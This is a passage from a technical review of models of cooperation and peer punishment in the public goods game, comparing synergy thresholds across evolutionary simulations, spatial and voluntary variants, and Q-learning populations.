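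Hintze and Adami had expected more mutation to lower the threshold, because it would produce more defectors and populations would respond by punishing more. When the threshold rose instead, they suggested that cooperators do badly in uncertain environments, as they had already found in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. That earlier study, *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), reported that populations switched from cooperation to defection at a critical mutation rate near 2.5 percent. When the researchers changed the rate during a run, the populations quickly adjusted to the new one.

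That explanation fits the repeated game better than the public goods game. Players in the repeated game base each move on the previous one, so when a partner suddenly mutates, its past moves become less reliable for predicting what it will do next. Players in the public goods simulations have no memory, and their choices don't depend on predicting others.

The payoffs suggest a simpler reason. When mutation introduces more defectors, punishers spend more on punishing, so fewer punishers remain to deter defection. The simulations fit this account, since the rise in p_P also occurred at higher synergy factors when mutation was more frequent. No run tested it directly, for example by letting only one of the two genes mutate faster.

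Extending the trend to very low mutation rates would be risky. According to Adami and colleagues, the theory of rare mutations, in which one new variant at a time spreads or dies out, applies only below a rate of about 1/N², where N is the population size. For 1,024 players that is about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the lowest rate in the 2010 paper, μ = 0.001, at which several variants still compete in the population.

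Frequent mutation also steadies the supply of punishers. If p_P drifts, two randomly chosen players share the same unmutated value with a probability of about 1/(1 + Nμ). From this one can work out how far the population's average p_P typically strays from one half. At μ = 0.02 the standard deviation is about 0.06, and at μ = 0.001 it is about 0.2. (These figures assume that all players are equally likely to reproduce. Since older players have higher scores, the real swings would be larger.)

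Cooperation at r = 4 requires 25 percent of players to punish. Drift alone would rarely push the average share of punishers that low at μ = 0.02, but would do so fairly often at μ = 0.001. Lower mutation thus helps punishers survive by introducing fewer defectors, but it also makes a chance shortage of punishers more likely.

### Raising and lowering the synergy factor

Hintze and Adami looked for hysteresis by slowly raising r and then lowering it while the population evolved. They used the same fine and cost as before and averaged 100 runs. Without punishment, the curves for rising and falling r nearly coincided. With evolving punishment at μ = 0.01, Adami and colleagues put the switch to cooperation at about r = 4.7 as r rose and the switch back to defection at about 4.2 as it fell.

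This gap of 0.5 is real but much narrower than the gap the equations allow without mutation, which runs from 1 to 6 if every cooperator punishes and from 3 to 5.5 if half of them do.

The threshold formula helps explain the smaller gap. A switch at 4.7 corresponds to about 7.5 percent punishers, and one at 4.2 to about 20 percent. While defection prevails, selection removes punishers and mutation keeps replacing a few. Punishing barely lowers a player's payoff when cooperation prevails, and it becomes more common. A population that has been cooperating therefore has more punishers than one that has been defecting, but never close to 100 percent.

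The paper instead emphasises the chance appearance of enough cooperators to tip the population. That could also contribute, because the average curves might be smooth even if each run switches abruptly at a different r. Averages over 100 runs can't distinguish the two explanations.

The two publications also interpret the loop differently. With the 2012 paper's expected threshold of 4.15, the downward switch occurs near the threshold and the upward switch occurs past it, so only defection persists beyond the threshold. The 2014 review instead describes cooperation as continuing well past the critical point. The 2012 paper also concludes that established cooperation can survive when r dips below the threshold, but its curves support this only if the threshold is taken to be the upward switch, or the value of 5 that applies without punishment.

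The gap is probably not permanent either. In the runs with a constant synergy factor, populations reached the same average endpoint wherever they started. This suggests that they can leave either state given enough time, and that a slower sweep would narrow the gap.

### Whether punishing evolved

If p_P only drifts, its average should be 0.5 and its variance 1/12, or about 0.083. An average well above 0.5 would show that selection favoured punishing, but neither paper found one at any synergy factor, mutation rate or combination of fine and cost.

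The simulations do show selection against punishing. When most players defected, p_P fell close to zero, far below the drift value of one half, because defectors who punished lowered their own payoffs and left fewer descendants. Adami and colleagues instead attribute the lack of punishment under defection to only cooperators punishing. But the two genes are independent, so defectors can punish too. If they couldn't, p_P would not affect a defector's payoff and would drift towards one half.

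Above the threshold, selection against punishing weakens because few defectors are left to punish. In the typical populations shown in the 2012 paper, there was almost no punishment just below the threshold, at r = 4. At r = 4.5, the distribution of p_P within the population was close to uniform, as expected under drift.

The hardest case to interpret is r = 4 with a high fine and a low cost, where p_C was about 0.8 and the average p_P rose to 0.5. The 2010 paper concludes from the variance that the gene was not drifting, and interprets this as a sign that populations punished strongly at some times and were more forgiving at others. It does not include the data behind this interpretation. The 2012 paper describes the same pattern in nearly the same words but concludes from the variance that the gene was not under selection. It adds that this holds as long as punishing has a cost, which is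 odd, because selection should be weakest when punishing is free.

Even an exact figure for the variance might not show whether selection favoured punishing. Suppose a lineage spends 80 percent of its time in cooperating populations, where p_P drifts, and 20 percent in defecting ones, where p_P is close to zero. Its average p_P would be 0.4 and its variance about 0.107, which is clearly different from the 0.083 of pure drift, even though selection never favoured punishing. A better test would measure p_P separately in cooperating and defecting periods.

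Hintze and Adami think of punishment as a catalyst that helps bring about cooperation, even though players seldom punish afterwards. Their best evidence is that cooperation began at a lower synergy factor when punishment was possible than in the control. They also point out that players punished most at the high fines and low costs that favoured cooperation, and conclude that players were using punishment to enforce cooperation.

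The second argument is weaker, because the causation could be reversed. Once cooperation spreads, there is hardly anyone to punish, so a high p_P barely lowers a player's payoff and the average drifts up towards one half. Players would then appear to punish more where cooperation succeeds, even if selection never favoured punishing. The introduction to the 2010 paper goes further and refers to the dominance of moralists, but with p_P at or below one half, moralist behaviour never made up a majority.

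The catalyst idea and the drift reading can both be right if mutation supplies the catalyst. Mutation gives p_P a new value that is one half on average, so punishers keep appearing whether or not selection favours them. Near the threshold, enough of them survive to make contributing worthwhile.

If so, the size of the effect depends on how the program draws its mutants. Foster and colleagues show that when payoffs don't influence a choice, any bias in mutation determines how often players make it. The same should apply to the choice to punish when there are no defectors. If new values of p_P averaged 0.1 instead of 0.5, drift would leave about 10 percent of players punishing, and the threshold would be 4.6 at best. The figure of 4.15 therefore depends partly on drawing new values evenly between 0 and 1.

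### Replications and related models

*Inclusive groups can avoid the tragedy of the commons* (Hintze, Staudacher and colleagues, 2020) is the closest replication and has the same lead author as the original study. It used the same evolutionary model but let groups pool part of their earnings and divide it equally. Without pooling, the game is the same as the original. Each combination of settings had 100 runs of 100,000 generations. Without punishment or pooling, cooperation again began at r = 5. When members pooled half of their earnings, the predicted threshold was 3, and the simulations matched it.

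The results for punishment also resembled earlier ones. Players who didn't contribute didn't punish either, and p_P drifted to 0.5 once cooperation was established. A higher fine lowered the threshold, and a higher cost of punishing raised it, but by less. Hintze and colleagues also describe the gene as drifting under cooperation, which agrees with the 2012 paper but not the 2010 one.

Hintze and Adami (2024) found further support for the threshold without punishment in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*. They again used 1,024 players, k = 4 and μ = 0.01, but replaced some co-players with artificial agents that followed fixed rules. As the formula implies, agents that always contributed left the threshold for the evolving players at about 5, however many of these agents there were. The threshold fell only when the agents copied the player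 they were grouped with, so that contributing brought more contributions in return. If a quarter of the co-players were copying agents, the theoretical threshold was 2.5.

In *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, Adami and Hintze (2017) arranged 1,024 players in a ring, and each played with its two neighbours (k = 2). Instead of reproducing, a randomly chosen player compared its strategy with an alternative and was more likely to adopt the better one. Without punishment, cooperation took over at r = 3, as expected for groups of three, and punishment lowered this threshold. The threshold depended on the fine but not on the cost of punishing, unlike in the well-mixed simulations.

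Adami and Hintze also derived a formula by treating players as atoms in a magnet. Cooperators and defectors correspond to atoms pointing in opposite directions, and punishment acts like an outside magnetic field that pushes players towards cooperation. With the selection strength they used and a fine of 0.8, the formula gives a threshold of about 2.3, and no fine brings it below about 2.2. They suggest that the magnetic field explains why punishment causes hysteresis, but their formula gives only one level of cooperation for each synergy factor, so it can't produce hysteresis.

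Benjamin and Sarkar (2018), two physicists from outside the group, criticised the magnet calculation in *Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit*. When they applied the method to a two-player public goods game, it predicted that free riders would outnumber contributors at any positive reward, even where contributing gives the higher payoff. Adami and Hintze had run into a similar problem when their first calculation, which maximised the whole population's payoff, gave a threshold of 1 instead of 3. They corrected this by maximising one player's payoff at a time and used the corrected version for punishment, so the criticism applies mainly to the first calculation.

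Benjamin and Sarkar used a different mapping, which puts the two-player threshold at a multiplier of 2, the size of the group. They also found that punishment encourages contributing, which independently supports the claim that fines make cooperation profitable at lower synergy factors. However, their players choose only between contributing and free-riding, and the fine is built into the payoffs, so the model can't show whether anyone would pay to impose it.

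## Evolutionary models that change the assumptions

The players in Hintze and Adami's simulations can fine only defectors. They cannot retaliate against whoever fined them or leave the game, they play with strangers drawn at random, and the pot's multiplier is fixed. Other researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time, and several of the changes affect cooperation more than the mutation rate did.

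Most of their papers give the fine for a single act of punishment, whereas β here is the total loss when all k co-players punish. In a five-player game, a fine of 1 per act therefore means β = 4, five times the value that Hintze and Adami used.

### Fining cooperators

In some laboratory experiments, free riders pay to fine the people who contributed. This is antisocial punishment, and the threshold formula extends to it easily. If a share ρ_A of the players fine cooperators, each cooperator loses βρ_A on average, and the threshold becomes

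r_c = (k + 1)[1 − β(ρ_P − ρ_A)]

With k = 4 and β = 0.8, the threshold is 3 if half the players fine defectors and nobody fines cooperators. It returns to 5 if half the players also fine cooperators. If half fine cooperators and nobody fines defectors, it rises to 7.

Antisocial punishment matters most when mutation supplies the punishers. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009) reported that moderate mutation rates can produce high levels of cooperation even in compulsory games. Frequent mutation kept moralists in the population although selection worked against them. But mutants in that game could only become plain cooperators, defectors or moralists, so the model left out antisocial punishment.

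*Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (Hauser, Nowak and Rand) adds the missing strategies. A strategy specifies whether a player contributes, whether they punish cooperators and whether they punish defectors, so there are eight in all. Groups have five members, r is 3, and each act of punishment takes 1 from the target's payoff and 0.3 from the punisher's.

When mutation is so frequent that every strategy is about equally common, the outcome is easy to work out. With only the original three strategies, a defector meets 1.33 moralists on average and loses 1.33 in fines. Cooperators lose a net 0.4 by contributing, and moralists lose another 0.4 by punishing, which averages to 0.2 over the two cooperative strategies. Cooperators therefore finish 0.73 ahead of defectors. With all eight strategies, cooperators and defectors each lose 2 in fines and lose equal amounts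 by punishing, so cooperators finish 0.4 behind, as they would without punishment.

Simulations with 100 players gave the same result over a wide range of mutation rates, and it held when Hauser and colleagues varied the strength of selection a hundredfold. Neither kind of punisher ever became more common than it would be by chance alone.

The two effects cancel exactly only if mutants are as likely to fine cooperators as defectors. If more of them fined defectors, part of the benefit would remain. But less uniform mutation does not necessarily help. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), García and Traulsen dropped the usual assumption that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any strategy, and the alternatives they tried led to less cooperation in a public goods game with punishment. Their later paper, *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation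 from an unbiased strategy space* (2019), allowed every possible strategy. Coordinated punishment could emerge in that model, but antisocial and opportunistic players limited its stability.

Hintze and Adami's simulations have no gene for fining cooperators. Judging by the payoffs, adding one would make both cooperation and defection more stable. A defecting population has hardly any cooperators to fine, so the gene would barely reduce its carrier's payoff and would drift towards one half, while selection kept the gene for fining defectors near zero. The synergy threshold would then approach 7. In a cooperating population, the gene for fining defectors would drift and selection would keep the new gene near zero, so the threshold would approach 3. At synergy values between 3 and 7, a population would tend to continue cooperating or defecting, whichever it was already doing.

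### Hitting back

The experiments may overstate how often people punish cooperators without provocation. *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* (Wolff, 2012) models revenge but leaves out unprovoked antisocial punishment, because experiments designed to separate it from retaliation had not found it. Those experiments took place in Western countries, and Wolff notes that comparable data from elsewhere were lacking.

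Three players stay together for an uncertain number of rounds. In each round they decide whether to contribute, then whether to punish, and then the targets can punish back on the same terms. The model has four types of player:

- Punishers contribute and punish defectors until somebody retaliates. They then stop punishing and become conditional cooperators.
- Conditional cooperators contribute as long as at least one other player did so in the previous round.
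- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, and then behave like conditional cooperators.
- Retaliators never contribute and always hit back.

In Wolff's main example, contributing has a net cost of 1 and gives each of the other two players 2, which corresponds to r = 2. Punishing costs 0.5 and takes 1.5 from the target. A retaliator grouped with two punishers loses 3 in fines in the first round and spends 1 on punishing them in return. After that, both punishers stop punishing it. Contributing would cost it 1 every round, so retaliating gives it a higher payoff if the group lasts more than four rounds on average.

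This limits how much repeated play can help punishers. In Roberts's model, longer relationships make punishment worthwhile because defectors give in. In this model, longer relationships also make it worthwhile to resist punishment, and punishers then no longer dominate the population.

When groups last five rounds on average and there is no mutation, punishers can die out, leaving a population that is half conditional cooperators and half defectors of the two kinds. The contribution rate is 50 percent in the first round, then falls to 37.5 percent because a quarter of the conditional cooperators are grouped with two defectors and stop contributing. A mutation rate of 1 percent raises these figures to 60.4 and 52.9 percent, because mutation keeps a few punishers in the population and they get reluctant cooperators to contribute.

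Punishment can also get cooperation started. In the same example, conditional cooperators can spread only once they make up more than a sixth of the population. Punishers can spread among reluctant cooperators and help conditional cooperators exceed that share, even if the punishers later disappear. This resembles Hintze and Adami's idea of punishment as a catalyst.

But punishment cannot keep everyone cooperating if there is any mutation. New defectors keep appearing, and punishers lose payoff by punishing them, while conditional cooperators don't. With shorter relationships and moderate mutation, the population cycles between cooperation and defection, and the periods of defection tend to last longer.

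Wolff's equations imply a synergy threshold, though Wolff doesn't present the results that way. With five rounds on average, the mixture of conditional cooperators and defectors exists when r is above about 1.93, whereas the threshold is 3 for a single round between three players. The mixture needs no punishers, so the reduction comes from reciprocity.

### Opting out

In the voluntary version of the game, players can avoid being exploited by staying out and receiving a fixed payoff σ, which is more than they earn when everyone defects (0) but less than they earn when everyone contributes (r − 1).

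Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, calculated how a population of M players divides its time between strategies. In their limiting case, players always copy whoever earns more, and mutations are so rare that one strategy usually takes over before the next mutant appears. The population then moves as follows:

1. Defectors exploit plain cooperators and replace them.
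2. Once everyone defects, staying out pays better, so non-participants replace the defectors.
3. A lone contributor among non-participants has nobody to play with and earns σ like everyone else. If a second one appears, the two can play together and earn more than σ. Plain cooperators and moralists are equally likely to take over in this way, because there are no defectors to punish.
4. Moralists resist defectors. They give way only to plain cooperators, who earn the same and replace them by chance, with a probability of 1/M for each such mutant.

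The last step is so much slower than the others that the population consists of moralists most of the time. With M players, the shares of time for cooperators, defectors, non-participants and moralists are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 2 : (M + 2), so a population of 100 consists of moralists 94 percent of the time. If nobody can opt out, the population ends up defecting.

Opting out thus removes the main obstacle for the first moralists, who no longer have to give up payoff to punish a whole population of defectors. Punishing still isn't profitable, since moralists never earn more than plain cooperators. The mechanism also applies only where participation is optional, and EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion*, an online tutorial on the model, notes that nobody can opt out of preserving the climate.

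Antisocial punishment undermines this mechanism too. Hauser and colleagues recount that when mutation is rare, allowing every kind of punishment stops selection from favouring cooperation in voluntary games. Cooperation can recover if non-participants can neither punish nor be punished. But they found that this protection backfires when mutation is frequent, because cooperators and defectors punish each other while non-participants escape punishment, which makes staying out more attractive.

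Another assumption is that people who leave have no further effect on the group. Patients who choose private healthcare may relieve crowding in public hospitals, and an expert who leaves a research group takes knowledge away from it. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, let each non-participant add an amount σ₂ to the shared pot, or remove it if σ₂ is negative. Their moralists do better in a direct contest with non-participants when

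r > 1 + σ − hσ₂

where h depends only on group size and is about 0.60 for five players. If staying out pays 1, this gives the following thresholds:

| Effect of each non-participant on the pot | Threshold from the formula | Synergy factor at which moralists held the population at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Removes 1 | 2.6 | above 3 |

The last row differs because moralists must replace non-participants quickly as well as win a direct contest. At r = 3, a single moralist among non-participants replaced them only 1.5 percent of the time, so non-participants dominated the population 85 percent of the time and moralists 13 percent.

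These thresholds are far below the 4.15 that Hintze and Adami found for compulsory play, but the results are not directly comparable because Song and colleagues assume rare mutation and fines five times as large, and exclude antisocial punishment.

Non-participants who add to the pot can also destroy cooperation. A period of defection ends only if non-participants do better than defectors, which for five players requires σ to be above about 0.60σ₂. If each non-participant adds 1 to the pot and earns only 0.5 by staying out, defectors earn more by staying in the game, so they never leave. Defection then took over completely at r = 3, although moralists had dominated 86 percent of the time when non-participants had no effect on the pot. Non-participants who reduce the pot make defecting so unrewarding that players leave the game even when leaving carries a penalty, and moralists could dominate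 until that penalty reached about 0.9.

### Returns that depend on the group

Some joint projects become more productive as more people join. *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2025) models this by increasing the multiplier from a baseline r₀ to r₀ + κ as the share of contributors rises from 0 to 1. The model uses the share in the whole population for global feedback and the share in the player's own group for local feedback.

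Full cooperation resists defectors if the share of punishers is above a minimum:

- without feedback: [1 − r₀/(k + 1)]/β
- with global feedback: [1 − (r₀ + κ)/(k + 1)]/β
- with local feedback: [1 − (r₀ + κ(2k + 1)/(k + 1))/(k + 1)]/β

The first line is the original threshold formula solved for ρ_P. Global feedback simply replaces r₀ with the multiplier that applies when everyone contributes. Local feedback does more because a player who contributes also raises the multiplier on everybody else's contribution and gets a share of the extra. In a five-player game, it lowers the required baseline by 1.8κ, compared with κ for global feedback. With β = 0.4 and κ = 0.5, the minimum shares of punishers are:

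| Baseline r₀ | No feedback | Global feedback | Local feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| 3.5 | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| 4.3 | 35% | 10% | none |

Full defection remains stable in every case, since there are too few contributors to raise the multiplier.

Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback partly relieves second-order free riding by reducing the number of punishers that cooperation needs. Plain cooperators and moralists receive the same increase, so a moralist still earns γρ_D less than a plain cooperator. When r₀ is 4.3, feedback is local, and punishing costs at least as much as the fine it imposes, more than half of the possible starting points still lead to full contribution, and cooperation no longer depends on punishers.

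*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, lets the multiplier depend in any way on how many cooperators and moralists a group contains. It shows that when mutation is rare and payoffs only weakly influence copying, only the multipliers in groups made up entirely of cooperators or entirely of moralists matter. In a mixed group, cooperators and defectors receive the same share of the pot, and these shares cancel out across all possible populations. They don't cancel out for a group in which everyone contributes, because it has no defector to receive a share.

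If the multiplier depends only on the number of contributors, its value under full contribution, r_n, determines the outcome. In a large population, selection favours each cooperative strategy under these conditions:

- plain cooperators: r_n > k + 1
- moralists: r_n > (k + 1)[1 − (β − γ)/2]

Punishment therefore doesn't change the threshold for plain cooperators. Because mutation is rare, at most two strategies are present at once, so plain cooperators face defectors without moralists to protect them. For the same reason, moralists usually face defectors without plain cooperators taking advantage of them. The condition for moralists is the one that Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak found in 2001 for moralists to win from more than half of the starting points. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, it again gives a threshold of 3.5.

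"Favours" here means only that a strategy takes up more than a third of the population's time, the share it would have by chance. In the five-player example with 100 players, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.04, the threshold for moralists is 4.26. At r_n = 4.5 and the selection strength used in most of the simulations, the equations give moralists 33.8 percent, defectors 34.3 percent and plain cooperators 31.8 percent, so selection favours moralists even though defectors are the most common.

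If groups of moralists have a larger multiplier than groups of plain cooperators, moralists have a direct advantage, even when punishing greatly reduces their own payoff. This overcomes second-order free riding by assuming that punishers make the project more productive. Some real punishers might do that, for instance by coordinating the work, but fining people doesn't by itself have that effect.

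### Playing with neighbours

Moralists can also win when they are separated from plain cooperators. In the grid model of Helbing and colleagues, players copy successful neighbours, and plain cooperators and moralists soon form separate clusters surrounded by defectors. Defectors invade the clusters of plain cooperators. If fines are large enough, moralists invade the defectors and take over the sites that the cooperators lost. The two cooperative strategies rarely compete directly, so the cost of punishing matters less than how well each strategy does against defectors.

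*Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) gives thresholds for a grid in which everyone plays in five overlapping groups of five. Without punishment, cooperators survive only if r is above 3.74 and take over completely above 5.45. With punishment, moralists can take over the whole grid at r = 3.5, where plain cooperators cannot survive. The fine can be as low as the cost of imposing it (β = γ = 0.6). Moralists can also win at lower synergy factors, but only with a higher ratio of fine to cost.

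How moralists win depends on the cost of punishing. At r = 3.5 and intermediate costs, raising the fine takes the grid from all defectors to a mixture of defectors and moralists, and then to all moralists. At costs above 0.51, the grid switches abruptly from all defectors to all moralists, with no mixture in between. At very low costs, below 0.013, moralists coexist over a range of fines with immoralists, who help them punish plain defectors while free-riding on their contributions.

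Frequent mutation breaks up the clusters here by scattering defectors through them, until the population behaves as if it were well mixed. This is nearly the opposite of its effect in well-mixed models without antisocial punishment, where it can help moralists. At r = 3.5 and β = γ = 0.6, moralists stayed dominant up to a mutation rate of about 0.001, but at about 0.01 and above, defectors spread through almost the whole grid. Hintze and Adami's standard rate of 0.02 is above that level.

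Rare mutation helps moralists take over faster. Once defectors are gone, moralists and plain cooperators earn the same, and the boundaries between them move only by chance. Helbing and colleagues started a grid of 1,600 by 1,600 players with 60 percent moralists and 40 percent plain cooperators. Without mutation, the proportions barely changed. With a mutation rate of one in a million, which produces two or three mutants per round of updates, moralists took over quickly. New defectors spread among plain cooperators, and moralists then replaced the defectors.

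This is one of the few models in which defectors help punishers, because on the grid they remove the moralists' competitors.

The spatial result also holds in larger groups. Moralists drove out plain cooperators in groups of up to 25, and random networks gave similar results. But the result does depend on players being unable to fine cooperators. According to Hauser and colleagues, an earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid found that antisocial punishment can stop cooperators from invading a population of defectors.

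### Paying into a punishment fund

In all the models so far, individuals decide for themselves whom to fine. In pool punishment, players instead pay into a fund before the game, and the fund covers the cost of imposing fines, much like paying for a police force. Players lose this money even if nobody defects. In the example used by Sigmund and colleagues, with r = 3 and a fee of 0.7, each member of a fully cooperative group earns 1.3 under pool punishment, compared with 2 under peer punishment.

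In return, the fund makes second-order free riders visible. Under peer punishment, moralists and plain cooperators behave identically when everyone contributes to the public good, so nobody can tell who would leave the punishing to others. With a fund, players who haven't paid in can be identified immediately and fined before defectors return.

In voluntary games, the winner depends on whether punishers also fine cooperators who don't help to punish. If they fine only defectors, peer punishers dominate a population of 100 about 95 percent of the time, even when pool punishers compete with them. If both kinds of punisher also fine these cooperators, pool punishers win completely. In compulsory games, each kind of punisher on its own loses to free riders.

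*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) found that a punishment fund can succeed in a compulsory, well-mixed game, even when defectors can set up a rival fund to fine cooperators. The groups had nine members, and money paid into a fund was multiplied before being spent on fines. Punishment evolved only if this multiplier was large enough and the fund fined both defectors and cooperators who hadn't paid in. Antisocial punishers then took over when the synergy factor r was low, and punishing cooperators took over when it was higher.

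These simulations began with all four strategies equally common, so a quarter of the players already supported each fund. That is a considerable advantage in a game with more than one stable outcome. Salahshour's results show that a fund can win from such a start, but not that one could arise among defectors.

The table compares the effects of each change.

| Changed assumption | Effect on the synergy threshold | Effect on punishers |
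|---|---|---|
| Players can also fine cooperators | Returns to k + 1 if both kinds of fine are equally common | Selection works against both kinds |
| Targets can retaliate | Not measured separately from the effect of repeated play | Can start cooperation, but cannot keep it complete under mutation |
| Players can opt out | Falls to about 1 + σ when mutation is rare | Dominate, unless antisocial punishment is possible |
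| Non-participants affect the pot | Falls if they help, rises if they harm | Can collapse if help to the pot makes defecting better than leaving |
| Returns rise with contributions | For five players, the baseline needed falls by κ (global) or 1.8κ (local) | Fewer are needed, but they still earn less than plain cooperators |
| Players interact with neighbours | Falls below 3.5 if fines are high enough | Replace plain cooperators, unless mutation is frequent |
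| A fund does the punishing | No single value; in compulsory games, low r favours antisocial funds | Need to fine cooperators who don't pay in |

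## Q-learning populations and the synergy factor

Q-learning agents can start to cooperate at much lower synergy factors than players who imitate each other, even when nobody punishes. In one direct comparison, cooperators first survived at r = 3.29 among Q-learners and at r = 4.59 among imitators. But much of this reduction probably comes from the Q-learners meeting the same neighbours every round.

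Experiments with table-based learners test the threshold formula only indirectly. Most use a lattice instead of a well-mixed population, some do not vary r, and where punishment occurs, the researchers impose it rather than letting the agents learn it.

### Cooperation without punishment

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 learners on a 100 × 100 lattice. They varied the synergy factor r and did not include punishment. Each learner played a five-player game with its four nearest neighbours. The three rows of its Q-table covered rounds in which most of its neighbours contributed, half did, or most did not. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.01.

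| How players adapt | r at which cooperators first survive |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.59 |
| Imitation, with everyone updating at once | about 4.80 |
| Q-learning | 3.29 |
| Q-learning, with the option to stay out | 2.02 |

The Q-learners also updated all at once, so 4.80 is the fairer comparison. These values mark where cooperation first appears, while Hintze and Adami's thresholds mark where it passes one half. At r = 4.60, just above the imitation threshold, only about 13 percent of the imitators cooperated. The benchmark also depends on the game's details. On Helbing and colleagues' grid of overlapping groups, imitators already cooperated above r = 3.74.

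At r = 3.32, a contributor gets back 0.66 of each unit it contributes and so gives up 0.34 a round. A learner grouped with four free riders earns 0 by defecting and −0.34 by contributing. If one of the four contributes, the learner earns 0.66 by defecting and 0.33 by contributing.

Both situations fall in the same row of the Q-table, for mostly free-riding neighbours. Defecting earns more in each, but it tends to return the neighbourhood to the state where everybody earns nothing. Contributing can lead to a round in which half the neighbours contribute and payoffs are higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate for contributing includes much of that later gain. Zheng and colleagues tracked one learner's estimates for this row and found that the estimate for defecting was higher most of the time, but the estimate for contributing occasionally exceeded it. At r = 3.4, contributing had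 the higher estimate more often.

Cooperation did not appear when the discount factor was too low or the learning rate too high. A learner with a low discount factor ignores the later gain, and in a learner with a high learning rate, the latest payoff overwrites earlier experience.

Imitators on a lattice form clusters of cooperators, but these learners formed no visible clusters. Once the population had settled, cooperators still earned more on average than defectors. A defector always earns 0.34 more than a cooperator with the same neighbours, so cooperators must have had, on average, at least half a contributing neighbour more than defectors. The evolutionary threshold formula assumes no such difference.

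### A threshold for patient learners

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, derived a formula for the point at which Q-learners begin to cooperate. They too used a lattice, varied r and left out punishment, but their learners had more information. Each learner knew its own action in the last round and how many of its four co-players had contributed, and it could act differently in each of its five groups. Cooperation appeared at r = 2.67, compared with 4.8 under imitation.

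Just above that value, the learners had begun to return favours. A free rider who had met one contributor would contribute in the next round, while the earlier contributor took a turn at free riding. A player who alternates like this in a group of five earns r/5 − 1 in one round and r/5 in the next. If everyone defects, each player earns 0 in both. Contributing is therefore worthwhile if

1 − r/5 < discount factor × r/5

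The left side is what the contributor gives up now, and the right side is the discounted value of the favour it gets back. Random actions sometimes interrupt the exchange. Allowing for this, Li and colleagues put the threshold at

r = 5 / [1 + discount factor × (1 − ε/2)⁴]

With a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.01, the formula gives a threshold of 2.66, very close to the simulated value. Simulations with other discount factors and exploration rates also agreed with the formula. The threshold is 5 for a learner that ignores the future, the same as for a selfish player in a single round, and it approaches 2.5 for a very patient learner that rarely explores.

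The learners in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues could not tell one contributing neighbour from none, so they could not reliably reciprocate when only one neighbour contributed. This may be why their threshold was higher, at 3.29.

The same reasoning shows what a fixed share of punishers would do. Contributing now also avoids an average fine of βρ_P, so with little exploration the threshold becomes

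r ≈ (k + 1)(1 − βρ_P) / (1 + discount factor)

This is the evolutionary formula divided by a factor for patience. With five players, β = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.6 without punishers and 2.1 if a quarter of the players punish. Players in Li and colleagues' game could not punish, so their results do not test this extension.

Patience lowers the threshold only if the same players meet again. In a large well-mixed population, a player who received a favour would almost never be able to return it, so the threshold should go back to r_c.

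### Staying out instead of punishing

In a second version of the game, Zheng and colleagues let learners stay out and receive a fixed payoff of 1. Cooperation then appeared at r = 2.02, close to the threshold for moralists in the evolutionary models with optional participation, even though this game had no punishers. Below r = 2, even full cooperation yields a lower payoff than staying out.

At first, staying out earned the most and became common, while defectors almost disappeared, which made contributing safe. At r = 2.11, a contributor in a group without defectors earns 1.11, slightly more than by staying out. If two neighbours contribute, one defects and one stays out, the contributor earns only 0.58. Learners came to contribute when more of their neighbours contributed than defected and to stay out otherwise, so a defector soon had nobody to exploit.

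Between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, raising the synergy factor reduced cooperation, because defecting became attractive enough to compete with staying out. Learners switched between the two, which made their neighbours' behaviour harder to predict. In this range, cooperation was highest at an intermediate discount factor, whereas elsewhere a higher discount factor always increased cooperation.

### When cooperators have to punish

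Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, added fines, but their learners chose only whether to cooperate or defect, not whether to fine. A cooperator had a 20 percent chance of having to fine every defecting neighbour, at a loss to its own payoff. The learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours on a lattice, so the population was not well-mixed and the game had no r to vary.

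The dilemma was mild, because cooperating lowered a player's payoff by only 0.1 per game and raised the partner's by 1.1. A two-player public goods game has the same ratio of loss to gain at r = 1.83, not far below 2, where the dilemma disappears. Without punishment, about 47 percent of the learners cooperated.

When each act of punishment cost the punisher 0.4, almost no agents cooperated in the end at fines of 0.60, 0.61 or 0.62 per act. At 0.63, cooperation fell at first but then recovered and settled at a high level. When punishing cost the punisher little, cooperation rose smoothly with the fine.

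Weak but costly punishment did worse than none because it lowered the payoff from cooperating. A cooperator with four defecting neighbours would lose an average of 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.32 a round by punishing them, and could avoid this only by defecting. If the learners had been able to cooperate without punishing, they would probably have done so, and cooperation might have stayed near 47 percent. The result is therefore evidence against compulsory punishment more than against punishment that players choose.

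Zhao and colleagues also found hysteresis. They set the fine at 1, slowly raised the cost of punishing from 0 to 1, and then lowered it again. The level of cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost was rising or falling. Hintze and Adami found hysteresis by varying r, so this result does not replicate theirs, but the likely cause is similar. When cooperators do the punishing, high and low cooperation can both sustain themselves.

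Chance affects the outcome in the range where both cooperation and defection are possible. Two runs with identical settings, a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525, ended differently, one in cooperation and the other in defection. The switch between 0.62 and 0.63 might therefore shift if someone repeated the runs.

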